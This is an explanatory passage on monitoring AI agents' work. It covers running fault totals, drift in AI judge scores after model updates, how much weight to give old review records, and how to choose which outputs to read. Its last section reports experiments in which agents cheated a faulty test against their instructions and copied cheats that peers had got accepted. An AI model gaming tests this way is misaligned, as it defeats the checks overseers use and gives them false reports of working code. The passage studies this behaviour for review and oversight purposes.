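Here x is 1 if the output was faulty and 0 if it was sound, and a is an allowance for the normal number of faults. The team investigates when the total goes above a limit.

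Suppose 5% of the shop's outputs are usually faulty, and the shop wants to know if the rate reaches 15%. It sets the allowance at 0.1, halfway between. The total then tends to fall by 0.05 per output at the usual rate, until it reaches zero, and to rise by 0.05 per output at 15%. Because the total never goes below zero, a long run of good work can't hide a later decline in quality.

With a limit of 2, ten reviews might go like this:

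| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The tenth output sets off the alarm. Three faults in ten could still be bad luck, and a higher limit makes such false alarms rarer but delays the real ones:

| Limit | Average gap between false alarms, at 5% faulty | Average delay before an alarm, at 15% faulty |
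| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 340 outputs | 31 outputs |
| 3 | 1,500 outputs | 49 outputs |

If the shop reads 50 random outputs a week, a limit of 2 would give a false alarm about every seven weeks and reveal a real rise in faults within three or four working days. A limit of 3 would give a false alarm about every 30 weeks and reveal a real rise after about a week. Rarer faults take longer to track, and noticing a rise from 0.6% to 1.8% would take roughly eight times as many readings.

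The outputs in the test should come from a random sample. If the shop used flagged outputs instead, an improvement in its risk score would raise the share of faulty ones and set off the alarm, even though the agents hadn't changed. When tired reviewers miss faults, the total stays low and the alarm may not go off when it should. The shop can check for this by planting errors.

### When an update changes the reviewer

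An automated reviewer's scoring can change suddenly when the underlying model changes. If a team accepts outputs that score 8 or more out of 10, that cut-off depends on how one version of one model assigns scores.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, then compared each version's top 30%. Because a model's scores vary from run to run, they also scored the proposals twice with the same version to see how much of the change in the top 30% came from the update.

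| Update | Average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part due to the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma is the most worrying case for triage because more than a third of the selection changed while its average hardly moved. A team that monitored only the average would have missed the change.

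The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless for ranking them. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who spot-checked them would probably have missed the problem. The model could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code, so teams need to test an update on their own kind of work.

Updates to commercial models can also change how strictly they score. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two versions gave scores on opposite sides of a fixed cut-off for 33% of a larger set of proposals. Zhang and Yang reduced this to 19% by adjusting the new scores to match the old ones on a small test set. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that severity changed in all five updates tested, by 19 to 133 points. Some updates made the grader harsher and others more lenient, so a team can't correct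 for the change in advance.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. If nearly all its scores are the same, the team should keep the old version. If the order has changed, the team should either score its outputs again or keep the old version. If the scores have only moved up or down, the team can adjust the cut-off. Zhang and Yang settled the details of this test after seeing much of their data, but the test gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models.

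*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when AI systems should act or hand over to people, suggests a simpler way to measure drift, as the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome. The shop could replay 500 old outputs through an updated reviewer. If 40 switched between "accept" and "send to a person", the drift would be 8%, and someone could read those 40. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a different answer to the same question. *RADE* therefore also recommends scoring correctness and testing each update on new examples as well as a fixed set. Since providers sometimes update models without announcing it, the shop should run the fixed set every week.

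### What an old record is worth

When the agent's own model changes, the team must decide how far to trust results from the old one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that whenever a provider releases a new version, the organisation should suspend the agent, discard its baseline of normal behaviour and validate the agent again before reinstating it.

The best reason for a reset is that a model that is better overall can be worse at particular things. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that the old model got right. No single signal, such as the model's confidence, predicted which cases would break for every kind of task. So a new model could fail on the refund code that the old one always handled well.

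Resetting everything takes a lot of reviewing, though. With new models arriving every four to eight weeks, the shop would hardly finish one validation before starting the next. Managers might then keep a worse model for longer to avoid the extra reading. Much of the old record also describes the work rather than the model. A file that has caused three incidents is probably still fragile, whichever model edits it.

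A team can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by counting old results at a reduced weight w:

estimated fault rate = (w × old faults + new faults) / (w × old readings + new readings)

Suppose the shop's reviewers found 20 faults in 400 outputs from the old model, a rate of 5%. With the new model, they find 6 in the first 50 outputs and 24 in the first 200, a rate of 12% at both points.

| Weight on the old record | Estimate after 50 new readings | Estimate after 200 |
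| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (full credit) | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| 0 (full reset) | 12% | 12% |

If the shop gave its old results full weight, it would still badly underestimate the new fault rate after 200 readings. A weight of 0.1 gives some protection against overreacting to an unlucky first 50 readings, and the old results soon have little effect on the estimate.

Past updates can help a team choose the weight. If p is the old fault rate, N is the number of old readings and τ is how much the fault rate typically changes from one version to the next, the old record is worth about

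p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)/N + τ²)

new readings. If τ is 3 percentage points, the shop's 400 old readings count for about 47, a weight of 0.12. Even a million old readings would count for only 53, because a longer record of the old model doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the new one differs. If τ is only 1 point, the 400 count for 217. If it is 10 points, they count for 5, which is almost a full reset. A team that hasn't yet been through several updates can only guess τ, so it should start with a low weight wherever a fault would be hard to undo.

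### Reading more, then less

After a switch, the shop should move some of its reading from flagged outputs to random ones, because its risk score was based on the old model's faults and may flag the wrong outputs. Suppose it normally reads 80 outputs in full each week, 60 flagged and 20 random. It could change to 40 of each. After four weeks it would have read 160 random outputs, and if none had a serious fault, the rate of serious faults would probably be below 2%. The shop could then return to its usual split in steps, and go back to 40 of each if the running total set off an alarm.

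The shop would learn more by running both models for a while and assigning tasks to them at random. A before-and-after comparison can mislead, because the shop may also have started giving its agents harder work. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 5% to 10%, the shop would need to read about 435 outputs from each model. That would take its whole review budget for nearly 11 weeks, longer than the 60 days' notice it can count on. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take only about 150 readings in total, or two weeks. A small team therefore has time to test for a large rise in faults before a forced switch, but not for a moderate one.

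### One fault, many suspects

A single fault can also change which outputs the team should read next. Suppose a reviewer finds that the refund fix assumes one refund per order, and the same agent has made 12 other changes that involve orders. The shop used to put the chance of a fault in each at 5%. It now thinks there is an even chance that the agent carried the same assumption into the other changes, in which case 60% of them are faulty. The estimate for each rises to 32.5%:

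0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%

All 12 should move up the queue, and the reviewer should also look at any that the shop has already accepted. If the first one is sound, the estimate for the others falls to 21%. It falls to 13% after two sound ones and 9% after three, so the reviewer can return to other work without reading all 12.

Faults can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited code that cheated the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams where agents could see each other's submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat that the system had accepted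 went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing marked its code as accepted. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Those rates would make a large difference to which outputs a team reviews. If 6 of 100 outputs came from agents that had seen a cheat, reading those 6 would uncover between two and three cheats on average, while reading the other 94 would uncover about two. To identify those 6, the team needs a log of which agents read which outputs.

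A cheat can spread even after a reviewer rejects it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat it saw, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In networks of agents, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. A team that finds a fault should therefore warn the agents that might copy it, and probably remove the faulty output from their shared files, although Vaid didn't test removal.

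The experiments also suggest how far to search. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that could be due to chance. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. So a reviewer should start with other work on the same task and anything else from the same conversation, and search further only if they find more faults there.

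Teams shouldn't use the 44% directly in their estimates, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even the copying of a teammate's faults can therefore stop, or start again, when a team changes models.
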